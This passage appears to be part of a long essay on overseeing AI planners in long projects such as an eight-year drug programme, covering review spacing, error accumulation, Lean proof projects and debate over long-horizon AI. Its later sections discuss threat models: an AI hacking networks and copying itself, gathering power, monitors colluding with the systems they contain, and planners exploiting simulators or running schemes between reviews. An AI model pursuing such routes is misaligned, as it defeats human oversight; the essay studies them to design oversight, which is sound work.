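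Help of this kind will have to keep improving, because the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that oversight is getting harder.

An AI adviser can also give the reviewer one more suggestion to accept too easily. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to help people judge an AI they know is usually right. Explanations don't reliably solve this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, and that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approvals can end up in training data, which would teach later planners to produce whatever tired reviewers let through.

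Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own. It may therefore help if the reviewer writes down a judgement of the quarter 12 plan before reading the AI's assessment. Any disagreements between the two would be specific points to investigate.

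## How errors accumulate and where to place the checkpoints

The drug programme's 32 reviews cover thousands of smaller actions that nobody reviews, and each of them can go wrong. Suppose a piece of work takes 100 steps, an AI system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

On average 99 of the 100 steps will be correct, so a progress report that counts correct steps can look excellent even when the work has failed. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) looked for this mismatch in 50 solutions that a language model wrote to grade-school maths problems. In eight solutions with a wrong final answer, an automated check marked at least 80% of the steps correct. In six of those it marked every step correct, because it could check the arithmetic but not whether the model had set up the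 problem properly.

The figure of 37% may be too high for language models, because they make more mistakes once their context contains earlier ones. It may also be too low, because people and AI systems often notice and fix mistakes.

### What reviews repair

Suppose a reviewer checks the work at regular intervals. If the work has a fault, the reviewer notices it 90% of the time and sends back everything done since the last review. The reviewer never rejects good work.

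| When the reviewer looks | Chance the finished work is right | Average steps of work | Average number of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 100 | 0 |
| Once, at the end | 85% | 233 | 2.3 |
| Every 50 steps | 88% | 155 | 3.1 |
| Every 10 steps | 90% | 109 | 10.9 |
| Every step | 90% | 101 | 101 |

For example, a stretch of ten steps is right with probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and faulty with probability 0.096. Reviewers miss a tenth of the faulty stretches, or 0.0096 of all stretches. About 98.95% of the stretches that pass review are therefore right (0.904 / (0.904 + 0.0096)), and the chance that all ten stretches are right is about 90%.

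In this model, the spacing of reviews affects how long the work takes much more than the quality of the result. A single review at the end gives an 85% chance of a sound result, but a failure sends everyone back to the beginning, so an eight-year drug programme would take almost 19 years on average. With a review every ten steps, it would take less than nine. Reviewing every step saves a little more work but requires about ten times as many reviews.

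The model overestimates how well late reviews work, since a reviewer is more likely to miss a fault buried in 100 steps than one in a single step. It also overestimates how many faults reviewers catch in general. Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even a reviewer who checked every step would, at that rate, raise the chance of success only from 37% to 42%.

The model also holds only if the company can redo faulty work, and it can't undo a step such as dosing a volunteer. The company therefore has to place a checkpoint before any such step, however recent the last review was.

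### Why final results say little about early steps

Reviews also help a company learn which kinds of step tend to cause failure, so it can do better in its next programme. A company that sees only final results has to work backwards to find the cause of a failure, and Emadi's paper calculates how far back it can trace one.

Suppose there are two ways to run quarter 1: a sound one that leaves the programme on track 72% of the time, and a faulty one that leaves it on track 50% of the time. Inspecting a moderate number of programmes at the end of quarter 1 would be enough to detect the difference. But suppose also that in each later quarter, a struggling programme has a 4% chance of recovering and a healthy one has a 4% chance of going wrong. The gap of 22 percentage points then shrinks by 8% per quarter. After 31 more quarters it is less than two points, so programmes with a faulty first quarter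 succeed almost as often as those with a sound one.

Emadi measures the difference between the two cases with a statistic called chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the gap. In this example it starts at about 0.2. If each later stage retains at most a fraction k of it, then after d stages at most kᵈ × 0.2 is left. The weaker the remaining signal, the more finished projects it takes to detect, and the number is roughly one divided by the signal. Turning this around gives the *critical horizon*, the furthest distance from the end at which final results can still identify a faulty stage:

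H = ln(nD) / ln(1/k)

Here n is the number of finished projects, D is the strength of the signal just after the stage in question (the paper's Δ²), and k is the fraction of that strength retained at each later stage (the paper's η). The full formula also accounts for how often the company is willing to be wrong, which makes little difference here.

Emadi applies the formula to a factory that makes computer chips in 50 stages. With k = 0.85, D = 0.2 and 10,000 test wafers,

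H = ln(2,000) / ln(1/0.85) = 7.60 / 0.163 ≈ 47

The factory's final tests therefore can't show whether the first few stages are at fault, so the factory needs at least one checkpoint along the way. If each stage retained 90% of the signal instead of 85%, the horizon would be 72 stages and final testing could cover the whole process.

Few companies ever finish 10,000 drug programmes. With n = 10 and the other numbers unchanged,

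H = ln(2) / ln(1/0.85) = 0.693 / 0.163 ≈ 4.3

If each stage is a quarter, the company can learn something about the last year of work from the results of ten finished programmes, but almost nothing about the seven years before it. With five programmes, this horizon is zero. Doubling the number from ten to twenty extends it by only 4.3 quarters, and the company would need about 770 to reach quarter 1.

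These horizons are upper limits. In one of Emadi's simulations, k was 0.7 and each comparison used 1,000 samples per case, so the formula gives a horizon of 26 stages. The test identified a faulty stage 89% of the time when that stage was one from the end, but by about 23 stages from the end it did no better than a coin flip.

A company could try to make up for the shortage by simulating each programme many times from the same starting point. The problem is that runs with the same starting point tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two runs is ρ, then W runs are worth only

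W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, 500 runs are worth about five. On the grade-school maths problems, Emadi found a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's attempts at the same problem, and 16 attempts were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Even so, five effective runs for each of ten programmes would extend the horizon from about 4 quarters to about 14, provided the simulator was accurate.

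### Even and uneven spacing

A checkpoint shortens the time that evidence of a fault has to last. If a reviewer inspects the programme at the end of quarter 8, a fault in quarter 5 has to remain visible for three more quarters instead of 27.

When every stage blurs the signal equally, the best schedule spaces the checkpoints evenly. The hardest stage to judge is the one at the start of the longest unreviewed stretch, so that stretch should be as short as possible. With m checkpoints there are m + 1 stretches, and making them equal minimizes the longest one. Emadi compared schedules with three checkpoints in a 20-stage simulation. Reviews after stages 5, 10 and 15 gave a worst-case error of 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a random schedule and 0.77 when all three checkpoints were near the start or near the end.

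One checkpoint can save a lot of money. In the chip factory, testing a finished wafer costs $10 and inspecting one partway through costs $50. At an error allowance of 10%, Emadi's formula gives a minimum of 13,700 wafers for judging the first stage from final tests alone, which would cost about $137,000. Adding one inspection after stage 25 reduces that to about 235 wafers at $60 each, or about $14,000.

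Stages that blur the signal more need closer checkpoints. In Emadi's method for this case, each stage uses ln(1/k) of a fixed budget, which is roughly ln(nD). The company starts at the first stage, goes as far as the budget allows, places a checkpoint there and starts again with a full budget. Emadi proves that no schedule can keep every stretch within budget with fewer checkpoints. In one example, a series of 50 contacts between a business and a customer, the early contacts blur the signal much more than the later ones, so the only checkpoint needed comes early, after contact 16.

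The company with ten finished programmes has a budget of 0.69. At k = 0.85, each quarter uses 0.16, so the company needs a checkpoint every four quarters, or seven in total. If quarters spent choosing a compound retained only 75% of the signal, they would need a checkpoint every two quarters. A large trial that follows a fixed protocol might retain 95% per quarter, and by this measure it could run for 13 quarters without a checkpoint.

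No company should leave a trial unreviewed for three years on that basis, because Emadi's method measures only how well people can later work out which stage was at fault. It leaves out the benefit of stopping a harmful trial early, or of denying a planner the time to set up a multi-step scheme. The method can give a minimum number of reviews for learning from experience, but safety will often require more.

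Reviewers' mistakes also use up the budget. If a reviewer misjudges the state of the programme 10% of the time, each review retains only (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 of the signal. That uses 0.45 of the company's 0.69 and leaves enough for only one and a half quarters. If the reviewer is wrong 20% of the time, the budget doesn't cover even one quarter. A company that finishes few projects therefore gains a lot from more accurate reviews but may gain little from more frequent ones.

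All these numbers depend on strong assumptions. Emadi assumes that the projects are independent runs of the same process, that each ends in either a pass or a fail, that the two cases being compared differ at exactly one stage, and that a description of a project's current state contains everything relevant to its future.

Drug programmes break these assumptions in ways that make learning both easier and harder. When a drug fails because it damages the liver, the company learns much more than that it failed, and a toxicologist may be able to trace the damage to the choice of compound eight years earlier. If nothing in the later quarters can hide or repair an early mistake, k is close to 1 and the signal hardly fades. But ten programmes run over twenty years will have used different AI systems, so they are not ten samples of one process. The four-quarter horizon is only an illustration, since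 0.85 is the paper's example value and doesn't come from drug development. Still, it casts doubt on whether a company could learn how to approve quarter 3 plans by watching how its programmes turn out.

### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research organization, wanted to know whether people could solve hard problems by dividing the thinking into small pieces, an idea it called factored cognition. At the end of 2018, Ought (2018) reported starting a project called Relay to see how people divide up a problem when nobody imposes a structure on them. In the resulting experiment, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists as relay programming, a chain of people worked on mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next.

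The method worked best when someone spotted a part of a puzzle that could be solved on its own. Several puzzles, for example, needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Other puzzles were harder to divide, and participants spent some turns just tidying the notes and writing clear next steps. One participant still thought about the experiment long afterwards when documenting projects to make them easier to resume. This evidence is informal and comes from a small experiment, so it is more useful for seeing where such chains get stuck than for estimating how often they do.

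Reading time puts a lower limit on the length of a step. If a newcomer needs six minutes to understand the notes, only four of the ten minutes are left for work. A puzzle that one person could solve in five hours would then take 75 turns instead of 30, even if nothing went wrong. Short steps are quick to redo, but every extra handoff adds reading time and another chance to lose information.

Steps can be very short when each one needs little information. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). They treated each move as a separate task and had several model calls vote on it until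 one answer was far enough ahead.

At 99% accuracy, a single model making all the moves would almost certainly make a mistake before finishing. Suppose instead that each move is put to a vote and an answer wins once it is three votes ahead. If each vote is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a million, and the chance of a perfect run rises to about 34%. Requiring a four-vote lead raises it to about 99%. Each extra vote required makes errors about a hundred times rarer, while the cost per move rises only slightly.

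The system finished the puzzle without an error, and also did so under a weaker rule in which the first answer to reach a set number of votes wins. A few moves took noticeably more rounds of voting than the rest. The researchers think it succeeded because the voters' errors were independent enough for the right answer to win even on those moves. If all the voters had tended to make the same mistake on one move, extra votes would only have added support for the wrong answer.

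The models in this experiment didn't have to plan, because the researchers gave them the known rule for choosing the next move in the Towers of Hanoi from the current position. The rule guided each step perfectly, as a perfect value function would. The result is strong evidence that a chain can carry out a very long plan reliably when each step has a clear right answer. We can't infer from it how well a chain would run a drug programme, where five planners could all vote for a supplier that turns out to be a bad choice.

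### How long a task AI can finish alone

The best step length also depends on how much work an AI system can do before it fails. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures this with the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a system completes with a 50% success rate. Task length here means how long the task would take a skilled person.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. If a typical task takes three hours and failures are equally likely at any moment, the figures imply time horizons of about 2.7 hours in October and 1.4 hours in March.

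With a time horizon of 2.7 hours, the agents fail half of the tasks of that length. Under the same assumption, they would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about two minutes, and they would complete ten three-hour tasks in a row about once in 2,400 attempts. These calculations show why companies don't run such chains without checks, but they aren't a forecast, because someone who sees that a task has failed can fix it or try again. People also finish long projects despite making mistakes every day.

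The failure rate also isn't constant, because success depends heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Four monitoring tasks in a row would all succeed about 39% of the time, and four coding tasks about 0.4%. A company should therefore space its checkpoints by the kind of work as well as by the time it takes. Using the same interval for both kinds of task would waste reviewers' attention on monitoring if the interval were short, and leave most coding failures undiscovered until late if it were long.

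Agents can nevertheless work through very long projects if they can test their own output. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents, without active human intervention, wrote a compiler, which translates code into instructions a processor can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. An average success rate of 46% per session would have ruined the project if every failure had been final. But a compiler's failures usually show up as soon as someone compiles a program with it, and a later session can fix them.

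### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In the longest successful chains so far, AI agents have translated known mathematical proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents running a version of Claude worked for 11 days and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. The final proof uses 29,500 of them.

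The first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of what others had done and stopped working together effectively. The project recovered when the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that organizes a proof as a network of linked statements. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, describes this network as its key idea. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and any other agent could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. An agent taking over could see the current state of the plan in the network instead of reconstructing the project from someone's notes.

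Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge, occasionally told the agents which parts to prioritize, and the agents did most of the detailed division of the work themselves. But the overall route came from a published simplification of the proof that Andrew Wiles completed in 1995, so neither Peng nor the agents had to work out how to get from the axioms to the theorem.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. This time 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, generating a third as much text and producing a proof a seventh as long. Anthropic gave them the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, for a total of 60 statements to prove. It also gave them a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 small results from the September proof. A lead agent divided the work among the other 999. They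 used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished.

The second run therefore weakens the claim that nobody needs to oversee the whole project. The lead was responsible for all 60 statements from start to finish, although people had already chosen the milestones. The run also used 47 results from an earlier success, so it doesn't show how the same team would have done from the beginning.

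### Larger proofs, with more human decisions

The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a much longer proof. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), engineers and mathematicians at the company directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, displays the blueprint the company gave the agents at the start. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the work was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

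The agents had to leave the published route at one point because they found that a 1986 argument depended on a false claim. The report gives a specific group as a counterexample. Two mathematicians, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, then worked with the project on a replacement that used ideas Solomon had published in 1976. A plan for a long project can therefore fail in the middle even when experts have relied on it for decades.

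A team based mainly at Tsinghua University has been formalizing parts of the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria, which is closer to a chain with human checkpoints. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) reports that the system reads the original papers and keeps a map of which results depend on which others and which approaches have failed. When it finds something doubtful, it pauses and asks a person to decide. Between January and August 2026 it completed four major theorems. Its longest run lasted more than nine days and went through hundreds of summaries as the context filled up.

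| Project | Time | Where the overall route came from | Who divided the work | What people decided along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, September | 11 days | A published proof | Agents, using a shared network of statements | Occasional priorities |
| Fermat, November | 28.7 hours | 60 statements and a short sketch from Anthropic | One lead agent | Nothing about the proof |
| Classification, Axiom | 24 days | A blueprint based on published papers | The blueprint, with 108 milestones | Staff directed the agents |
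| Classification in part, FormaTheoria | About six months | The original papers | The system, using its own map | Doubtful points |

In each of these projects, mathematicians had already published most of the long-range plan, so no AI system had to invent one from nothing. The agents passed this plan along in a blueprint, list or network. The long-range goal was stated openly in each handoff, which was one reason the agents could work together.

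### What the proof checker contributes

The proofs contain so many steps that even very reliable agents would have failed without checks. If each of the 29,500 theorems in the September proof had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would have been about 5%. The longest sequence of dependent results in FormaTheoria's map has 458 levels. At 99% reliability per level, the chance that the whole sequence is right would be about 1%.

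Lean changes this because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. A mistaken attempt uses time and computing power, but later agents never build on it. In the earlier model of reviews, Lean corresponds to a reviewer who checks every step, catches every logical error and never gets tired. The agents can therefore fail thousands of times and still produce a correct proof.

Human reviewers of mathematics do much worse. Wiles presented his proof in 1993, and experts needed two months to find a serious gap, which took him a year to repair. Mathematicians announced the classification as complete in 1983, but a gap remained until 2004, when a 1,221-page work filled it. Axiom's agents found 34 more serious flaws in the published arguments, according to 虎嗅网, yet the theorem is true. Sometimes a faulty step still leads to a correct result, or later workers can repair it without starting again,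 which contradicts the assumption behind the 37% calculation that any single mistake ruins the result.

A checker like Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it proves what people intended. Anthropic therefore used a separate program to confirm that the theorem in its proof matched the standard Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because everyone agrees on what that theorem says, the two checks together established that the proof had the right goal as well as valid steps.

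Most long projects lack both kinds of check. A drug company can test the code that converts volunteers' weights from pounds to kilograms, and a program can compare each contract with the budget, but no program can confirm that the company was right to drop its back-up compound in quarter 3. FormaTheoria's division of labour might still transfer, with automatic checks handling every step they can settle and the system stopping for a person at the rest. The doubtful points in mathematics were rare enough for this to save people a lot of work, but in a drug programme they would include most of the decisions that determine whether the drug reaches patients.

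## Whether a chain can match a planner that spans the whole project

A company that keeps people in charge of the decisions no program can check has to worry about competitors that don't. If one AI system could plan all eight years of a drug programme much better than a chain could, a company using the chain would lose business, however safe the chain was. In 2022 Barak and Edelman argued that the difference would be small, because AI's greatest advantages lie in short-term work.

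### A firm with a human head and a firm without one

Barak and Edelman's thought experiment compares a firm that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with a firm run entirely by AI. They chose this comparison because people will also have powerful AI tools, so an AI with hostile long-term goals would have to beat humans who use them. For it to win, they say, AI systems with long-term goals must exist and be so useful in several key fields that anyone without them would be at a severe disadvantage. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the second.

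They count winning a game of chess, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as short-term goals, because people can judge the product on its own merits. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. A strategy for maximizing a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has carried it out. A quarterly drug plan falls in between, because the reviewer can judge now whether a study is well designed, but not whether it was the right study to run.

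One reader objected that scientists and engineers also work towards distant goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture when it was far from obvious that it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

In the human-led firm, the AI adviser has to explain how its recommendation would improve something the chief executive can measure. For example, it might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. In the AI-run firm, the strategy may have no short explanation. It may be like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and replies can justify, and it works only if the firm keeps following it. In the discussion of the essay, Barak suggested calling a strategy purely long-term if progress on short-term measures can't explain it. A chain gives up such strategies. Its reviewer can approve a plan that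 loses money this quarter, but only if there is another reason to think the programme is better off.

### How much foresight intelligence can buy

Barak and Edelman think such long-range strategies are of little use outside games, because much of the distant future is unpredictable to anyone. Complex weather models easily beat simple rules over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. They expect the same in business and politics, where intelligence should help most with questions that are hard but still answerable.

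Large gains in ability can produce small gains in foresight. For example, if forecast errors double every quarter, a planner that starts with measurements 1,000 times more accurate can forecast only about ten quarters further ahead, because 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000. Still, ten quarters is almost a third of the drug programme, and a company with that much extra warning could book the best clinics before its rivals knew they needed them. Another participant in the discussion said that in war, too, forecasting the weather one day further ahead than the enemy could be a major advantage.

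Barak and Edelman also argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. But in Swedish army entrance tests, the men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored only about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much.

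Christiano thought this was the weakest point in the essay, and Edelman agreed that it might be. Companies also choose executives for experience, charm and other qualities, so the people they pick are less intelligent on average than if they chose for intelligence alone. Suppose success depends equally on 16 independent traits, including intelligence, and companies hire the top 0.1% of people by combined score. Those hired average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on that score, but only 3.37/√16 ≈ 0.84 on each trait. This almost exactly matches the Swedish figure, even though more intelligence always helps in this model. Barak accepted that intelligence far beyond the human range might make a large difference to leadership, but saw no evidence that it would.

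### Growth and slow processes

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the essay misapplied chaos theory. Weather varies within limits, so its starting point eventually stops mattering. But resources and technology aren't near any limit that matters yet, and economies have kept growing for a long time, so early differences in growth persist. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 5% a quarter and the other by 3%, after 32 quarters the first will be 4.8 times its original size and the second 2.6 times. A planner can predict which will be larger without foreseeing any particular event in year eight.

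Barak replied that simple rules are the best way to predict the predictable part of the future, and that the rest is noise in the long run. In the example, the rule is to grow faster, and a reviewer can measure growth every quarter. Kosoy answered that fast and slow processes affect each other, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now.

Drug companies already plan this way when they start work on tablets years before they need them, and an experienced reviewer knows enough to approve it. Kosoy is right that the distant future is partly predictable, but this puts a chain at a disadvantage only if the predictable part contains valuable patterns that an AI can find and can't explain to the reviewer. Nobody in the discussion had evidence of how common such patterns are. One reader noted that the burden of proof is uneven, because an AI needs only one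 such strategy with a large advantage, while the essay has to give reasons to doubt all of them.

### Winning with short plans

An AI might also win without unusual foresight. One participant suggested that it would stick to short, simple plans where its advantage was greatest, such as breaking into computer networks and copying itself to as many machines as possible. Another suggested that it could gather money and influence without a plan for using them. This would look normal in a business, and even a planner worse than humans at long-range strategy might gather enough of both to act decisively later.

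Barak expected hacking to remain a contest in which defenders also have AI tools. Those who defended the essay asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed at gathering power than ambitious people with the same tools. If it had no great advantage over them, the deterrence and cooperation that restrain people might restrain it too.

Christiano thought this underestimated how much people would rely on AI to contain other AI. If many systems had goals that conflicted with human interests, the systems meant to contain the others might join them instead. A chain could have the same problem on a smaller scale if the planners, the monitors and the reviewer's adviser are all the same model.

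A chain that matches a long-range planner's performance isn't necessarily safe, because even a three-month plan allows enough time to break into a network.

### The 2022 premises in 2026

In their essay, published shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. That claim is out of date, since developers now routinely use it to train language models for programming and mathematics.

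Their reason for expecting long tasks to be difficult still has some force. If each of 32 steps has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 3% of attempts reach the final reward, so the planner has few successes to learn from. AlphaZero could learn despite this partly because a program can return to a chess position and try another move, whereas a drug company can't return to quarter 5. But a planner may not need much training on eight-year outcomes. Christiano argued that after learning about the world from short tasks, a model could probably learn to pursue distant goals with a little more training. He also thought most long-range planning consists of short pieces of reasoning about long-range questions.

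Barak and Edelman also expected short-term training to keep systems focused on the short term by default. They gave the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained to predict one token at a time. If a model keeps repeating a word, the first few repetitions are poor predictions, but later ones are easy to predict. A model that maximized its total score over a long text might make the poor predictions early to get the easy ones later, but GPT-3 didn't do this. The example is good evidence about ordinary next-token training, but weaker evidence about a company that keeps training on problems it discovers late, which Christiano expected to lengthen a system's aims.

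One participant asked Barak whether he was predicting that AI in 2026 would be unable to work mostly on its own for long periods. He predicted that such a system would consist of pieces that each make progress people can understand, just as a self-driving car would cross the United States by driving from one point to the next. The second Fermat run fits this forecast well, because its agents built the proof from separate statements. However, the lead agent was responsible for the whole project, the role the essay predicted humans would keep.

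The essay's prediction that AI would make a better engineer than chief executive fits what Google DeepMind reported in October 2026. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which is much closer supervision than a quarterly review. But the same pattern would appear if AI were overtaking people at everything, starting with shorter tasks. A better test will be whether human-led firms can still compete once AI no longer needs help with the engineering.

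### When looking less far ahead works better

A planner can also do worse by looking further ahead. In 2015, Nan Jiang and colleagues analysed a planner that learns its model of the world from limited data, and *POMRL* (2022) restates their result. The planner finds the best policy for its model using a discount factor γ, then follows that policy in the real world, where its performance is measured with a larger discount factor. The *planning loss* is how far it falls short of the best possible policy.

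A discount factor of γ gives an effective horizon of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 corresponds to ten steps. Let H be the effective horizon for judging success. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound on the planning loss becomes

loss ≤ (H − h) + 2eh²

where e measures the possible error in the model and shrinks as the planner gets more data. The first term is the cost of neglecting the distant future. The second is the cost of trusting a faulty model, and it grows with the square of the planner's horizon.

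If e stays the same as h changes, the bound is lowest at h = 1/(4e). For H = 32 and e = 0.02, that is 12.5 steps, where the bound is about 26. At the full 32 steps the bound is 41, which is more than the planner could lose, so it is no guarantee. Four times as much data would halve e and double the best horizon to 25 steps. In the full theorem, e also rises with h because more policies can look best over a longer horizon, which gives the planner more ways to mistake noise for a good plan.

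These are worst-case limits, but *POMRL* also compares discount factors in an experiment, using models estimated from different numbers of observations. With more observations, the planning loss fell and the best horizon became longer. Giving the true model more weight in the planner's estimate had the same effect.

*HaM-World* (2026) found a similar trade-off in four simulated control tasks. The researchers kept the trained model the same and changed only how far ahead it searched. The best distance was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at the usual six steps, and planning took three to five times as long.

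Poor long-range performance can also come from a bad measure of progress. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model that learns to predict a simple simulated world. The version that predicted the next step best was the worst at reaching distant goals. The versions also differed in how much of the recent past they used, so comparing only three wasn't enough to identify the cause.

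*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traced a failure of this kind to the planner's objective. With the original objective, the planner reached goals 25 steps away 94% of the time, but goals 100 steps away only 26% of the time. With an objective based on time, it succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. With a sound objective, the most accurate model also became the best long-range planner.

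The researchers conclude that an objective has to account for whether the planner can reach the goal. For example, a spot behind a wall may be only a metre away but take many steps to reach. Likewise, a drug programme can look close to approval but have years of work left. If the reviewer can estimate the remaining work accurately, a chain of short-horizon planners may do nearly as well as a single planner that spans the whole project.

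All these experiments were run in small simulated worlds. Jiang's result also supports short horizons only while the planner's model is poor. As AI systems get better at predicting how drug programmes develop, the best horizon will lengthen, and a fixed three-month limit will hurt results more.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone where it estimated a human would play with a probability of one in 10,000. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and Go players now admire the move.

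A human expert approving each Go move in advance would probably have rejected this one. The expert might have let other programs play thousands of games from the position and approved the move if it usually won. This check works because Go has exact rules. A drug company would need a simulator that accurately predicted how patients, suppliers and regulators would behave, and planners could learn to exploit its mistakes.

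AlphaGo's developers also had good reason to trust surprising moves, because the program had played an enormous number of games with clear results. A drug planner has no comparable record. Suppose it makes ten surprising proposals, and one would save four quarters while the other nine would each delay the project by one. Approving all ten would save four quarters but lose nine. A reviewer who can't tell the good proposals from the bad does better to reject them all unless more than one in five is good.

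An AI-run firm would accept all ten proposals if its planner couldn't distinguish the brilliant one from the other nine. The chain's disadvantage comes when the planner can identify the good proposal but can't convince the reviewer. This should become more common as planners improve.

### Sixty-four weeks of review

Reviews also add time. If each of the programme's 32 reviews holds up the work for two weeks, they add 64 weeks to eight years (416 weeks) of work. This delay stays the same when AI speeds up the work, so it becomes a larger share of the total time.

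| Speed of the work | Weeks of work | Weeks of review | Reviews as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 416 | 64 | 13% |
| Twice as fast | 208 | 64 | 24% |
| Ten times as fast | 42 | 64 | 61% |
| A hundred times as fast | 4 | 64 | 94% |

Even if the work took no time, the programme would run only 7.5 times faster. The speedup would be smaller in a real drug programme, because AI can't make a volunteer's liver respond faster. If half the original work can't speed up and the other half becomes ten times faster, the programme takes about 293 weeks, and reviews account for 22% of that.

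A rival that skips reviews would finish 64 weeks earlier only if its planner makes few serious mistakes or detects them itself. Otherwise, the rival would lose time to rework that reviews would have prevented, as in the earlier example of a 100-step project.

The company could shorten the delay by letting staff continue work that makes sense whatever the reviewer decides, such as analysing blood samples they have already collected. It could also hold a review every 13 calendar weeks, regardless of how much work has been done. At ten times the speed, it would then need only four reviews and would finish in about 50 weeks instead of 106. But each planner would do as much between reviews as once took two and a half years. Its planning horizon would still be three months, with ten times as many actions in which to carry out a harmful scheme.

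### Who would want a longer planner

In a 2022 report on AI systems that seek power, Carlsmith gave several reasons to expect demand for systems with longer-term aims. People and institutions have long-term goals, and will want AI to run factories, manage scientific experiments and pursue political results. Humans can stay involved by doing some of the work themselves, but they will increasingly slow it down as AI gets faster. It may also be cheaper to train one general system that can pursue many goals than a separate system for each job. Training on tasks with many steps may also produce longer-term aims whether or not anyone asks for them.

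Carlsmith also described how a company might automate a chief executive's planning without giving any single system that job. One system would predict how a plan would affect long-term earnings. A second would write plans that the first predicts will do well, a third would predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth would divide them into tasks. None of the four would aim to maximize earnings, but together they would plan for that goal. A person could take over one of these roles, but this would keep some human control only if that person's decisions constrained what the other systems did.

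He was cautious about predicting which tasks will need AI that combines planning towards goals with a broad understanding of the world, including how to gain and keep power in it. People have often wrongly assumed that a machine must do a task the way humans do it. If systems without that combination could do some of those tasks just as well, he would find that a substantial comfort.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay doubted that the human-led firm would stay human-led. The reader roughly estimated that Jeff Bezos could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day, while an AI could take in tens of millions of times as much. If a central decision-maker benefits from all that information, the AI-run firm has an advantage. If AI advisers digest it so thoroughly that only one choice looks sensible, the human chief executive adds little. In chess, human-computer teams used to beat programs playing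 alone, but Barak and Edelman presume that the human partner would now be superfluous.

Companies can't yet buy a reliable planner for the whole drug programme. OpenAI's figures for its research agents imply that their time horizon roughly doubled between March and October 2026, to 2.7 hours. If growth continued at that rate, agents would reach a 50% success rate on three months of one person's full-time work (about 520 hours) in roughly five years, and on eight years of work in roughly eight. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, and progress may speed up. Agents have already worked for much longer on tasks that a computer can check, as in FormaTheoria's run of more than nine days.

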